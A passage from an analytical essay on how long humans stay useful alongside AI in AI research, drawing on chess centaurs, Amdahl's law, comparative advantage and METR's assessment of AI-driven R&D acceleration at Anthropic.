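Slow verification therefore probably delays the day when AI overtakes researchers, but it does not necessarily lengthen the complementarity period, which starts on that day. It could even shorten the period, because people with poor feedback more often override AI when it is right. Other things that make research hard for AI may also delay that day without lengthening the period. The period is long only if people can correct the errors that AI still makes after it has overtaken them.

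Research also consists of many linked tasks, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an AI working alone has a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each. It would complete 67% of its projects (0.98^20). A supervisor who catches half of these mistakes and causes none would raise that to 82%, a gain of 15 percentage points from cutting the risk at each step by one point. A person who is useful at a single step could also affect the outcome of the whole project. But if a supervisor's wrong overrides raise the risk at each step to 3%, only 54% of projects succeed.

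Someone also has to choose the goal. *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job* quotes the essayist David Oks, who argues that a human with a coding agent still beats the agent alone, partly because someone has to tell the agent what they or their company wants. A person adds most when they know something the AI doesn't, and people know their own wishes better than an AI does.

People may need only one sentence to say what they want, and in a fair comparison the AI working alone would get that sentence too, just as a chess engine is given the rules. Choosing which of fifty ideas is most likely to produce a better model is a different kind of decision, because later results show whether the choice was good and an AI can learn from them to choose better. When OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities, it is probably including both kinds of decision, and only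 the choice between ideas is likely to be a lasting test of research skill.

Finally, research problems tend to get harder as people solve the easy ones, and new problems may bring back a human role, as antibodies and RNA did in the protein trials. Mowshowitz quotes a similar argument by Yinan Na, who thinks taste changes faster than automation can capture it and so could create endless work. Mowshowitz objects that new tasks keep people useful only if they do them better than AI, or at least add something. He expects that once the cyborg era is over, AI will do any new jobs from the day they appear.

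In the protein trials, experts did relatively well on the new categories partly because AlphaFold lacked suitable data for them. An AI that had learned from a much wider range of problems might not be as far behind on a new one, so the trials don't settle whether experts would do as well in research.

### What could make the period shorter

Each of the earlier fields had its own program. AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol did not affect the work of protein researchers, and even within a field, a program that took over one task often did not take over related ones. A new general-purpose model may improve at writing code, searching the literature, designing experiments and reviewing results at the same time. A researcher who is no longer needed for one of these tasks would then have less time to be useful in another before it is automated too.

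But the improvement is very uneven. The agents in the shadow evaluations were much better at engineering than at research judgement. A general system used for everything may also repeat its own mistakes when it reviews its work, a risk that separate programs do not create. Shi and colleagues found that models from two companies shared more errors with each other than with people. A researcher could therefore remain a useful second reader for some time after becoming less accurate than the model.

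AI is also improving faster than chess engines did. In the override model, the time a human stays useful is proportional to the time the AI's errors take to halve. If that halving time fell from two years to four months, the 7 to 11 years that humans stayed useful in freestyle chess would become 14 to 22 months. These figures only illustrate how much the pace matters, because AI might have to improve more in research than it did in chess before people stopped helping, for the reasons above.

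A correspondence chess player could think for days without any disadvantage, but research teams care how many results they get in a month, and waiting for people can reduce that number. Suppose an AI alone runs ten experiments a week and 70% of them give a usable result. If a person reviews every plan, the share rises to 80%, but the number of experiments falls to five. The AI alone then produces seven usable results a week, while the team produces four.

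If the laboratory has only enough computing power for five experiments a week, however, the team does better, with four usable results against three and a half for the AI alone. Human review is therefore most useful where each experiment takes a lot of computing power, as with large training runs, and least useful where experiments are quick and take little. Mowshowitz argues more generally, against Krier, that involving slow humans "is not cheap" and that the work may need very few of them.

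### When AI helps to build its successor

A better chess engine did little to help programmers build the next one faster. Engines could play test games against each other, and later programs learned from games they had played themselves, but programmers still had to think of the changes and write them. A language model that can write training code and run experiments helps build its own replacement. If it shortens the time to the next model, it also shortens the time people have to improve on either one.

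The extreme form of this process is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs and develops its successor entirely without people. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had not reached that point and that doing so was not inevitable. A weaker feedback loop, in which AI helps human researchers work faster, can begin much earlier.

The best outside evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

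The result depends a good deal on METR's method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of treating the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

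Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program can grade. They also report that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger.

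People also still do an important part of the work the report describes. Most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said one of METR's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). METR therefore measured a speedup in human–AI teams, which is evidence for the feedback but doesn't show how the same AI would have done alone.

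Whether the feedback grows depends on what else limits progress. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. He also recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central figure is right, the feedback has been stronger than Greenblatt expected.

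In other fields, people moved into improving the tools. The feedback also threatens that work, because building and repairing the tools is the job that AI is taking over in AI research. People might move up again, to deciding what the next system should be able to do, but they would have no further toolmaking work to move into.

### Why a small human role matters more in research

In chess, the last human contribution was small. Centaurs led engines by about 40 Elo points in the Freestyle Battle of 2014, an expected score of 56% instead of 50%. When centaurs lost that lead, engines went from slightly weaker than centaurs to slightly stronger, and the pace of everything else stayed the same.

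A small human share of a research project can limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 95 days' worth of the work while people still do the other five at their old speed. Even if the AI needed no time at all, the project would take five days, so the total speed-up cannot exceed 20 times. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With h for the share that people still do and s for the speed-up of the rest,

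total speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s).

| Speed-up of the automated 95% | Total, with people doing 5% at the old speed | Total, once AI also does that 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |

If AI is ten times as fast as people, letting it take over the last 5% of the work they still do makes the project about one and a half times as fast. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the same change makes the project about six times as fast. Research could therefore speed up abruptly when the human role ends, even if people had been doing very little of the work for years.

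The formula assumes that people and AI work one after the other and that nothing else is slow. But people could review one project while the AI works on another, or a company could hire more reviewers. Training runs and the arrival of new hardware may also not get any faster. If waiting for hardware took another 5% of the original time, the highest possible speed-up would be 10 times with people and 20 times without them, so removing people could at most double the pace.

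Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how such limits might look in practice. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet benchmark scores were rising only 1.9 times as fast. The formula gives 1.9 if 48% of the original work still went at the old speed and the rest went 12 times as fast. The 48% is only illustrative, because the productivity figure came from informal polls and interviews and describes the latest model, whereas the 1.9 covers a whole year. Some of the slow part could also be computing time.

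Part of the gap may also come from AI speeding up work that has little value. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered the possibility that AI speeds people up more than 20 times on code that nobody would have bothered to write before, and that this code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. With a 20-fold speedup, the extra code would be worth one to four times as much as the ordinary code a person could have written in the same time. Counting lines of code would then make the human steps look like a tighter bottleneck than they are.

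The same arithmetic gives a company a reason to remove people early. In the 100-day project, with AI working at 100 times the old speed, the human step takes five of the remaining six days. Skipping it would allow about six projects in the time of one, which might be attractive even if each were somewhat worse. People could then lose their role while they were still improving the quality of the research.

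### Being useful and being worth employing

Comparative advantage gives economists another reason to expect people to keep working beside a stronger AI, though discussions of the cyborg era often confuse it with complementarity. In Econlib's example, a master weaver does everything twice as fast as an apprentice, including winding yarn onto bobbins. The apprentice still winds the bobbins, because every hour the master spent on them would be an hour away from the loom.

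The AI version replaces the master's time with computing power. Suppose that in an hour a computer running an AI can design 20 experiments or check 10 reports, while a person can design one experiment or check two reports. The AI is faster at both, but if every computer is busy, a person who checks two reports frees 12 minutes of computer time, enough for the AI to design four more experiments. The laboratory gets more done with the person's help, although the person checks the reports no better than the AI would.

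This is a reason to employ someone while computing power is scarce, whether or not they improve the AI's answers. It doesn't guarantee good pay. If an hour on the computer costs $5, those 12 minutes are worth $1, and that is the most the laboratory should pay for an hour of checking. For $50, it could buy ten more hours of computer time instead, unless none was available.

In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith argues that people could always have plentiful, well-paid work however good AI becomes, but he doesn't claim that they certainly will. Oks goes further towards joining the two ideas. He asks whether people working with AI produce more in total than AI alone, and treats a yes as a sign of comparative advantage. The person checking reports does add to total output while computers are scarce, but doesn't make the AI's work more accurate.

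Human researchers could also remain useful while very few of them have jobs. Three senior researchers who each stop one disastrous training run a year would clearly improve a company's results, but they would fill almost no jobs. A long complementarity period in AI research could therefore coincide with heavy job losses among researchers. Hiring could also continue even if the period were short, while chips remained in short supply.

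In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) presents a theoretical model of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. He distinguishes bottlenecks, the work that is essential for growth, from accessory work. As computing power expands, the economy automates every bottleneck but may leave some accessory work entirely to people. They would still have jobs, with wages tied to the value of the computing power needed to replace them, but the expansion of computing would determine the pace of growth.
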